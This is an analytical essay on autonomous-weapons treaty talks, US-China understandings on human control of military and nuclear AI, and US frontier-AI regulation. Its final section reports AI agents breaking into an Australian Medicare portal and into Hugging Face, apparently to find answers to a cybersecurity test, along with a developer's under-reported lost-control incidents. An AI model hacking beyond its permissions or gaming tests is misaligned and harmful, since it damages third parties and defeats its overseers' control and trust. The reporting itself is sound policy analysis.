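|---|---|
| "Protocol" | A treaty text, legally binding on the states that joined it |
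| "With the presumption of a protocol" | A binding form as the starting point, even if some provisions were voluntary |
| "Binding and non-binding elements" | Legal force for at least part of the text |
| "Prohibitions and restrictions" | A ban on some weapons and limits on others |
| "Negotiate" | Bargaining between governments over the terms of an agreement |

At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", but it no longer said that the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone from the draft. The talks on a binding mandate collapsed just before five, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

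The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument. It will recommend whether the text should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and the parties will decide once the group has finished. The recommendation and the decision both require consensus.

"Negotiate" may have been the least important of these losses, because a mandate to "elaborate" can still produce a binding treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a UN resolution to set up a committee that would "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted the finished treaty in 2024. But that committee was told from the start to write a convention, while the expert group's mandate leaves open whether it is writing law. Without the words "prohibitions and restrictions", the group could fulfil its mandate with a list of good practices.

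### Russia, the United States and China

Russia and the United States behaved differently in the talks, though news reports often name them together as the countries that blocked a treaty. Russia obstructed both the procedure and the substance. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. Russia also argued that existing law governs the technology and that the talks must take account of states' defence interests.

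The United States put its objections in writing and proposed an alternative. It would accept an instrument as long as it was voluntary. Løvold says American diplomats weakened the text alongside the Russians during the week, but attributes the objections in the last few hours to Russia. Since one veto was enough, nobody can tell whether the United States would have blocked the two o'clock draft alone. It might have accepted that draft, which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

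The two governments had also differed in earlier talks, when Russia opposed more than the United States did. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* reports that both objected to treating human control as a critical issue, while Russia also objected to the possible development of a framework for autonomous weapons. The United States had since become more flexible on the content. In 2023, three years before the word "prohibitions" was dropped from the mandate, it joined six allies in submitting draft articles on prohibitions and other measures based on existing law.

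In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to do more than its users expected. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend it at any time.

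This sounds close to the expert group's approach, but its effect depends on how many of the five features a weapon must have to be banned. If it must have all of them, China's ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy. The tank-hunting drone would be allowed even if nobody could recall it, because it does not learn during its mission. China could therefore support a prohibition in Geneva without giving up any weapon it is likely to build. Although China supports rules in principle, it abstained on the first General Assembly resolution in 2023.

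### Whether existing law is enough

The United States made the fullest recent case against a treaty in its working paper of 4 November. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the main arguments. The United States argues that international humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, and that nobody has established that they are inherently indiscriminate or cause excessive injury, the usual grounds for restricting a weapon under the CCW. It adds that autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians" compared with weapons that lack them. It also argues that states can agree on voluntary rules faster than on a treaty, update them as technology changes, and avoid having different rules for countries that ratified a treaty and those that did not.

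On this view, each state should apply the law through its own procedures, as the United States does with legal reviews and Directive 3000.09. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that Washington also feared a treaty might restrain only the countries that obey it.

The claim about civilian safety is plausible for some weapons, such as a missile that can recognise a bus and turn away. It is a good argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but a weaker one against the expert group's approach, which would leave such a missile legal and restrict only how armies use it.

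Supporters of a treaty agree that existing law applies, but they object that governments have no agreed standard for how much human control it requires. Two armies could apply the same rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution and still reach different conclusions about sending a drone to search ten square kilometres for tanks. One army's lawyers might be satisfied if the commander checked the area for civilians beforehand. The other army's lawyers might conclude that nobody can weigh the harm from a strike without knowing where and when it will happen.

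Rosen thinks existing law is largely adequate for military operations, but calls the idea that states clearly agree on how it applies to AI "the most pernicious myth" in the debate. The United States partly conceded this in its submission to the UN Secretary-General, acknowledging that states expected different outcomes because they disagreed about which weapons were under discussion. National procedures cannot resolve such disagreements because each government interprets the law for itself. The Pentagon, for example, uses its own undefined standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

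A treaty could be just as vague. The ICRC wants to preserve "meaningful human control", and "meaningful" is not obviously clearer than "appropriate". Negotiators might choose a vague phrase because every government could interpret it as permitting its own weapons. The ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people would be more useful, because a lawyer could apply it without deciding how much control is enough. But armies would find it harder to accept, since soldiers on foot are among the most common targets in war.

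The American argument for voluntary rules would be stronger if the United States were still promoting them. It has stopped work on the Political Declaration, declined to endorse the A Coruña text and voted against UN talks on military AI. Its proposal in Geneva would have taken until about 2031, three years longer than Schialer's plan for a treaty.

### Achievement or empty agreement

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to start in 2026 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward" in a statement (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous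 weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Negotiators told NPR that the mandate was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function (*Killer robots*, 2026).

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called it "an empty agreement". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states had put off the problem for two more years.

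The older mandates offer some support for the optimists. In 2021 the parties told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group must now write the instrument itself. This progress took five years, and in all three mandates the parties avoided deciding whether the result would be legally binding. The group also cannot produce anything that Russia or the United States refuses to accept.

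### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. They could call their own conference, as Canada did for landmines, or ask the General Assembly to adopt a treaty by majority vote. The Assembly did this with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it. Either route would remove the veto, so governments could restore the phrases they lost in Geneva.

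The United States and Russia would probably stay out of such a treaty, though they are among the states it most needs to restrain. The treaty could still affect them indirectly. American forces largely avoided anti-personnel mines for years without joining the Ottawa treaty, and arms companies might not want to sell weapons that many of their customers had banned. But mines had lost much of their value to the United States, while autonomous weapons are becoming more useful to almost every army. The countries that left the Ottawa treaty because of the threat from Russia might refuse to join a new one for the same reason.

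It is also unclear how many of the treaty's supporters would follow. A government that asks for negotiations in the CCW risks little by asking, because it knows the United States or Russia can block them. Joining a treaty over American objections would be a more serious commitment, particularly for NATO members that expect to fight beside American forces. The 50 states behind the October call are a better guide to likely membership than the 163 that voted for the resolution, and even some of those 50 might hesitate.

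The new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that did not specify a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources", but the states accepted one. The seven states that proposed quick negotiations could still start preparing a separate treaty while the expert group works, which would give Russia and the United States some reason to compromise in Geneva. If the seven wait and the group fails, armies will have had two more years to buy and use the weapons that a treaty would restrict.

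## The United States and China on military AI and nuclear weapons

The United States and China have not joined the latest international text on military AI, but they have begun to make agreements with each other. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump has since met Xi several times. After one of these meetings, in November 2026, his administration announced a broader understanding on military AI, though China did not mention it in its account of the meeting.

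### One sentence in Lima

The nuclear agreement is a single sentence. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents saw a need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. The agreement is not legally binding, and the two governments announced no procedure for implementing or verifying it.

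Biden and Xi had agreed a year earlier, at Woodside in California, to work together on AI safety and risk. Their officials met for talks in Geneva in May 2024, and each government co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the two countries had never made such a statement before and had been unable to agree on it at Woodside. When a reporter asked why China had accepted it after refusing to endorse the Seoul summit's text two months before, Sullivan said they would have to ask Beijing, according to The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

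The wording may partly explain why China agreed to the Lima statement. The Seoul clause covered "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 was similarly broad and kept a human "in the loop" for both informing and executing nuclear decisions (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. American officials may have accepted narrower wording to get China's agreement, or China may simply have preferred a statement it had negotiated with Washington to one that dozens of other governments were signing.

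Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything about either technology, and he thought a basic principle was a good place to start. He admitted that the incoming Trump administration had given no assurance that it would honour the agreement.

### What the sentence leaves out

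The most serious omission is early warning. Software that combines satellite and radar data could wrongly report that missiles are on their way. The president would have a few minutes to respond and no independent way to check the report. If he ordered a launch, a human would have made the decision, as the Lima sentence requires. The operator of the Patriot battery that shot down an American jet in 2003 had the same kind of control.

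The sentence also leaves out targeting, as does the Senate's draft defence bill. AI could draw up the list of cities and bases a leader chooses from, and decide which options appear first. The sentence does not cover what happens after the order, when software might assign missiles to targets or pass the command to the crews.

It also does not cover conventional weapons, although they could start the crisis that leads to a nuclear decision. An autonomous underwater drone might attack a submarine without recognising that it carried nuclear missiles, and the submarine's government could easily conclude that someone was trying to destroy its nuclear forces. The Lima readout addresses military AI in general, but the leaders only stressed the need to weigh the risks and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

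Like the American pledge on anti-satellite tests, the nuclear statement required little of anyone. Political leaders have strong reasons to keep the power to start a nuclear war in their own hands, whatever their rivals do. The agreement is therefore poor evidence that China or the United States would accept a limit that harmed its interests. One important difference from the anti-satellite pledge is that the main rival, China, agreed to the nuclear statement.

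### Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had moved AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two governments. DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, was more cautious, referring to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

The governments discussed AI in September alongside their trade negotiations, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026). When Xi came to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue, set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

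After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account was much vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and wanted AI always to remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions.

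| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for incidents | An "AI" dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A human takes part in any major military operation | AI remains under human control |

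If Bessent described it correctly, the Shenzhen understanding goes well beyond Lima because it covers conventional weapons. But the evidence for it is a television interview with Bessent, a minister who does not run the armed forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

The words "major" and "involved" are also vague. A general who orders an offensive is a human involved in launching it, even if thousands of drones then choose their own targets. The Pentagon could probably keep every weapon that Directive 3000.09 allows and still honour the understanding, and so could China.

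The two governments have not settled on a name for the technology. American officials announced in September that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's version of the agreement uses "AI" throughout, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both versions. The difference is trivial, but it suggests that each government wrote its own account of what they had agreed.

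Although Trump is willing to deal with Xi, he told other Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). American diplomats have objected at the UN that international bodies might gain authority over American forces. That objection does not apply to a private understanding between two presidents.

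### What China asks for

China set out its general position in a paper submitted to the CCW in December 2021. The paper called on countries, "especially major countries", to develop military AI prudently and responsibly and not to seek absolute military advantage. China also wanted rules that all countries could help write. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 repeated the appeal for prudence, and Li Chijiang said again in A Coruña that countries should not seek absolute advantage.

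The Lima readout's language on prudence is therefore very close to language China had been using for three years. Washington usually hopes other countries will adopt its phrases, as many did with the Political Declaration, but in Lima it seems to have adopted China's.

China's principles suit a country that is behind in the technology. It loses nothing by asking the leader not to seek absolute advantage, and "prudent and responsible" is even harder to test than the Pentagon's "appropriate". China has kept investing in military AI despite the principles. They could still be sincere, since a weaker power has good reason to fear a rival it cannot keep up with.

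Beijing also uses AI diplomacy to win partners. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media presented Trump's interest in AI talks as a sign that he feared China was gaining the upper hand. In September, China reported that Xi had proposed at the Washington talks that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). This puts China on an equal footing with the United States, which may matter to Beijing as much as the proposal's content.

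### What norms between rivals are for

Some officials and analysts think that norms restrain only countries scrupulous enough to follow them. Their best example is the Soviet biological weapons programme. NSPM-11 reflects the same worry about America's competitors. Trump made a milder version of the argument in September. He agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

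This argument depends on restraint being a sacrifice. Others think that norms can serve both sides by preventing accidents. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at the think tank CNAS, makes this case in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He first disputes that there is an arms race. Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals whose military spending grows by more than 10 percent a year, and sometimes by 25 percent, compared with a normal 4 or 5 percent. In fiscal year 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, or 0.7 percent of its budget.

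That figure is now old, and the Pentagon has since made AI a priority. The spending test has also become harder to apply, because armies now use the same frontier models as civilians. Scharre could treat most private investment in AI as civilian, but a company's spending on a better chatbot may now also improve military software.

His more durable point is that countries can harm themselves by competing even without an arms race. He calls this a security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make others less safe, and they respond in kind. In military AI, the competition is partly over speed. If one army automates its decisions to react faster, its rival may feel compelled to do the same, until neither can control how a battle escalates. Automated trading has caused similar trouble in financial markets, where prices have crashed within minutes. Market regulators can impose circuit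 breakers that halt trading, but rival armies have no common regulator to impose a pause.

Countries may also compete by fielding systems before they have finished testing them. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure from a funding deadline, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure didn't come from a foreign rival, so the case supports his argument only indirectly, but fear of China could easily put the same pressure on an AI programme.

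A third group treats norms as a means of competition, because whoever writes the standards can favour its own technology and gain influence over those who adopt them. Scharre and two CNAS colleagues, Jacob Stokes and Josh Wallin, combined this view with the case for preventing accidents in November 2025, in Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*. They wanted Washington to do three things:

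- help allies build military AI that works with American systems, partly by sharing models, technical standards and testing methods;
- build on the Political Declaration to spread good practice in testing around the world;
- work with China on dangers that both countries share, while still trying to stay ahead of it.

On nuclear weapons, they proposed extending the Lima agreement to other nuclear powers and working out how to implement and verify it. Britain and France had already made similar statements. Russia's agreement would matter more than theirs but would be much harder to get.

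The administration has followed only some of the CNAS advice. It has opened talks with Beijing but let the Political Declaration lapse. The United States now discusses AI safety with its main rival but avoids the forums where most of its allies discuss it, which is unusual for a country that wants to lead.

The CNAS proposal is also in some tension with itself, because it describes standards partly as an advantage that Washington can use to pressure Beijing. Chinese officials can read the proposal, and this description gives them a reason to refuse even a sensible standard if it comes from the United States. A rule against fielding untested early-warning software would protect both countries, but China might accept it more readily if Switzerland or Singapore proposed it.

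### An illustration: when restraint pays

A simple model shows where these views differ. Two rival states are each developing a new AI system. Each can restrain itself and finish testing before fielding the system, or race and field it before testing is finished. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. *c* is the harm from accidents that racing causes.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
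|---|---|---|
| Restraint pays | 4 | 0 |
| Racing pays | 5 − *c* | 2 − *c* |

Let *p* be a government's estimate of the chance that its rival will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − *c*, which simplifies to 3*p* + 2 − *c*. Restraint is better when 4*p* > 3*p* + 2 − *c*, which simplifies to *p* > 2 − *c*.

| Cost of accidents (*c*) | Racing against a restrained rival | Racing against a racing rival | Restraint is better if *p* exceeds |
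|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 2, which is impossible |
| 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If accidents did no harm, a government should race even when it is certain that its rival will hold back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister described in A Coruña, and it persists until *c* rises above 1. Between 1 and 2, the right choice depends on how much the government trusts its rival to hold back. At 2, any chance that the rival will hold back is enough to justify doing the same, and a government that holds back alone does no worse than if it had raced.

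People who think norms restrain only scrupulous countries implicitly assume that *c* is below 1. Lewis argued that safety benefits a country whatever others do, which assumes that *c* is at least 2. Confidence-building measures are most useful when *c* is between 1 and 2, where a government would like to hold back but doubts that its rival will.

Suppose a government believes that *c* is 1.2 and *p* is 0.6. Racing is worth 2.6 and restraint 2.4, so it races. Its engineers then collect records of failures and near misses, and the government concludes that accidents would do more harm than it had thought. It raises its estimate of *c* to 1.5, which lowers the value of racing to 2.3 and makes restraint the better choice. Transparency can also make restraint the better choice, even if *c* stays at 1.2. If the rival reveals enough about its testing to raise *p* to 0.85, restraint is worth 3.4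 and racing 3.35.

The model supplies a reason, missing from Lewis's argument, why American safety practice might influence China. Chinese planners have to estimate *p* from what they can see of the United States. They can see the proposed cuts to the Pentagon's testing office and Hegseth's preference for speed, both of which should lower their estimate. A well-funded testing office would raise it, but only if they believed what they saw. Soviet scientists, for example, did not believe that Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme.

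This simplifies real decisions. An accident can harm other countries too, so a government that counts only its own losses will race too often. Better engineering could also make it safer to field a system quickly, which would lower *c* and weaken the case for waiting. And governments deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats can expect its rival to respond later.

### Hotlines, incidents and shared tests

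American and Soviet warships used to shadow each other so closely that some collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, one of the Cold War measures that Kahn cites as precedents for military AI. It required ships to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side. Each navy had to give a few days' notice of exercises that might endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from both navies met every year to go over what had gone wrong.

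Neither side gave up any ships under the agreement. It covered behaviour that captains could see for themselves, and a collision could hurt either crew, so both navies had reason to comply. The same approach would suit some military AI. For example, the two countries could agree on how close an autonomous vessel may come to a crewed warship and what signal it should give.

The new incident channel would help when something goes wrong anyway. If an American drone boat lost its link near Taiwan and headed for a Chinese frigate, an American officer could call to explain that the boat was malfunctioning and what the Navy was doing to stop it. The Chinese officer would have minutes to decide whether to believe this, which would be easier if earlier calls had turned out to be true. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes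 this case in its title.

So far the channel is mostly a plan. Berkowitz reported in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each government would tell the other. It might be better suited to an incident involving a civilian model that escapes its developer's control than to one involving a stray drone, since Bessent and the Treasury led the work on it. A hotline also works only if the other side answers, and high-level military contacts between the two countries have stopped before. The Lima readout welcomed their resumption over the previous year.

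Ian Reynolds makes a more ambitious proposal in CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*. He wants experts from several countries to write shared benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, for military and diplomatic uses of AI. Some would test whether a model that advises on foreign policy tends to recommend escalation. His suggested benchmarks for early-warning systems would begin to fill the biggest gap in the Lima agreement.

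In such a test, experts from both countries might assemble data on real missile launches, civilian rockets and misleading signals such as sunlight on clouds. Each country would run its own software on the data in private, then report how often the software missed a launch or raised a false alarm, and whether the safeguards against an accidental launch worked. Neither would have to show the other its code. Because the test would measure failures at one particular job, it would also partly answer Khlaaf and Myers West's objection to broad tests of general ability.

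Reynolds acknowledges that governments may hide poor results to protect their reputations, or decline to take part to avoid revealing what their systems can do. An army could also train its software on the published test and get an excellent score that was a poor guide to how the software would perform in a real crisis. Even so, the exercise might be worthwhile because each side would learn about its own software. A government that discovered a high rate of false alarms would have a strong reason to fix it, whether or not it reported the result.

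Bessent has endorsed a modest version of this, saying before the Shenzhen summit that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command. Testing methods are easier to share than results, and they are one of the few areas where American experts have much to offer. But to share its methods, a government needs people at home who use them.

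### The difficulty of verifying software

None of these measures would prove that a country was keeping its promises. Inspectors can count missiles and recount them later, but a military AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy in minutes. An inspector who examined one copy could not know whether the armed forces were using another, or whether engineers had changed the model the next day.

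Cryptography can solve part of this problem. Engineers can compute a short code, called a hash, from a file, and the hash changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector could use the hash to confirm that the software in a weapon is the version that passed a test. The inspector would still need access to enough weapons to be confident about the rest. Few armies would give a rival that access, because someone who can study a system can also look for ways to defeat it.

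Human control is even harder to verify, because it depends on what people do as well as on the machine. A launch console may require an officer to press a button, but an inspector cannot tell from the button whether the officer would question the computer's advice. The Lima agreement also concerns the most secret equipment either country owns, which China and the United States are very unlikely to let each other inspect.

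They could instead exchange information that is hard to fake. Officers could explain how they train crews to respond to a false alarm, or invite the other side to watch an exercise in which the early-warning software fails. A country could still cheat, but it would find it tedious to keep up a false version of its training in front of professionals for years. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could start there by agreeing on what counts as an incident and who should answer the phone when one occurs.

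## American rules for AI companies and the incidents of 2026

Lewis wrote about military AI, but a similar argument applies to civilian AI. Other governments will probably be more willing to follow the United States on AI safety if American rules keep American companies' models under control. AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. In June and July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the time, federal oversight of frontier AI was voluntary, and California was the only state with a frontier AI law in force.

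### Voluntary federal testing

President Biden's executive order of 2023 made developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025. His administration kept the Commerce Department's testing body, the AI Safety Institute, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says Biden's officials designed this testing to mirror the safety institutes of Britain and the European Union, so the United States was partly following others.

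CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers, mainly for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

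On 2 June Trump ordered officials to design a framework for testing the most advanced models. It could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that companies can decline to take part. The White House finished the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. Other governments can't copy the testing procedure until they can see it.

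Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no binding rules, as *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes.

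CAISI has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Foreign governments have more reason to trust a test result from technical staff than one that the president's advisers may have influenced.

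Even if every company took part, testing before release would miss some of the danger, because developers often use new models internally well before they sell them. The agent that entered the Australian portal was an internal one.

### Three state laws

States have passed binding rules while Congress has not. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy, but Illinois passed a new AI law the following summer.

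California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

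| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

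Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Like the California and New York laws, it covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In California and New York, a company writes its own framework and no outsider has to check that it follows it.

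The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer that just meets the revenue threshold would lose at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a first violation. Publicity may be the stronger incentive to comply, especially for a company that wants to sell to governments.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

The portal publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government presented to parliament in November. Someone at OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public files.

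| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal had a weakness | 88 |
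| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It then waited about four weeks before emailing Services Australia's inbox for public tip-offs. In the email, OpenAI offered a briefing and said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information, deleted anything or kept its access. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, summarises the Australian account in similar terms and adds that the agent wrote files to an internal server.

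The two sides therefore largely agreed about the damage but not about the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "unacceptable", raised it in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Australian officials account for nine days of the delay, the time they took to pass the news from an inbox to the prime minister's office, and OpenAI accounts for the other 83.

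No American AI rule in force at the time required OpenAI to notify Australia. The federal framework was voluntary and unfinished, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. California's SB 53 was in force, but it requires companies to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the victims or their governments.

The breach probably did not count as a reportable incident in California either. As signed, SB 53 mostly defines a critical safety incident by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and a catastrophe requires more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer can also qualify, but only if it shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. An agent copying files from a statistics portal does not obviously meet any of these tests.

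If SB 53 had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to tell California by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Australia. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August. But both deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident, so neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded what its agent had done. A rule requiring better monitoring of internal agents might have saved more time than a shorter deadline.

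### What changed after the Hugging Face break-in

In July, about 700 agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

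OpenAI then promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had opposed. OpenAI was under investigation and may have hoped the request would improve its standing, but the request also supports the view that the law was too narrow. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

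It is harder to credit the break-in with changing federal policy. The White House finished its testing framework a few weeks afterwards (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026), but Trump had ordered that work in June. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes ways to strengthen the June order and objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

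California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. He also says the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents of lost control but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If his numbers are right, foreign governments have been judging OpenAI on about a third of the incidents.

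OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the company's spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

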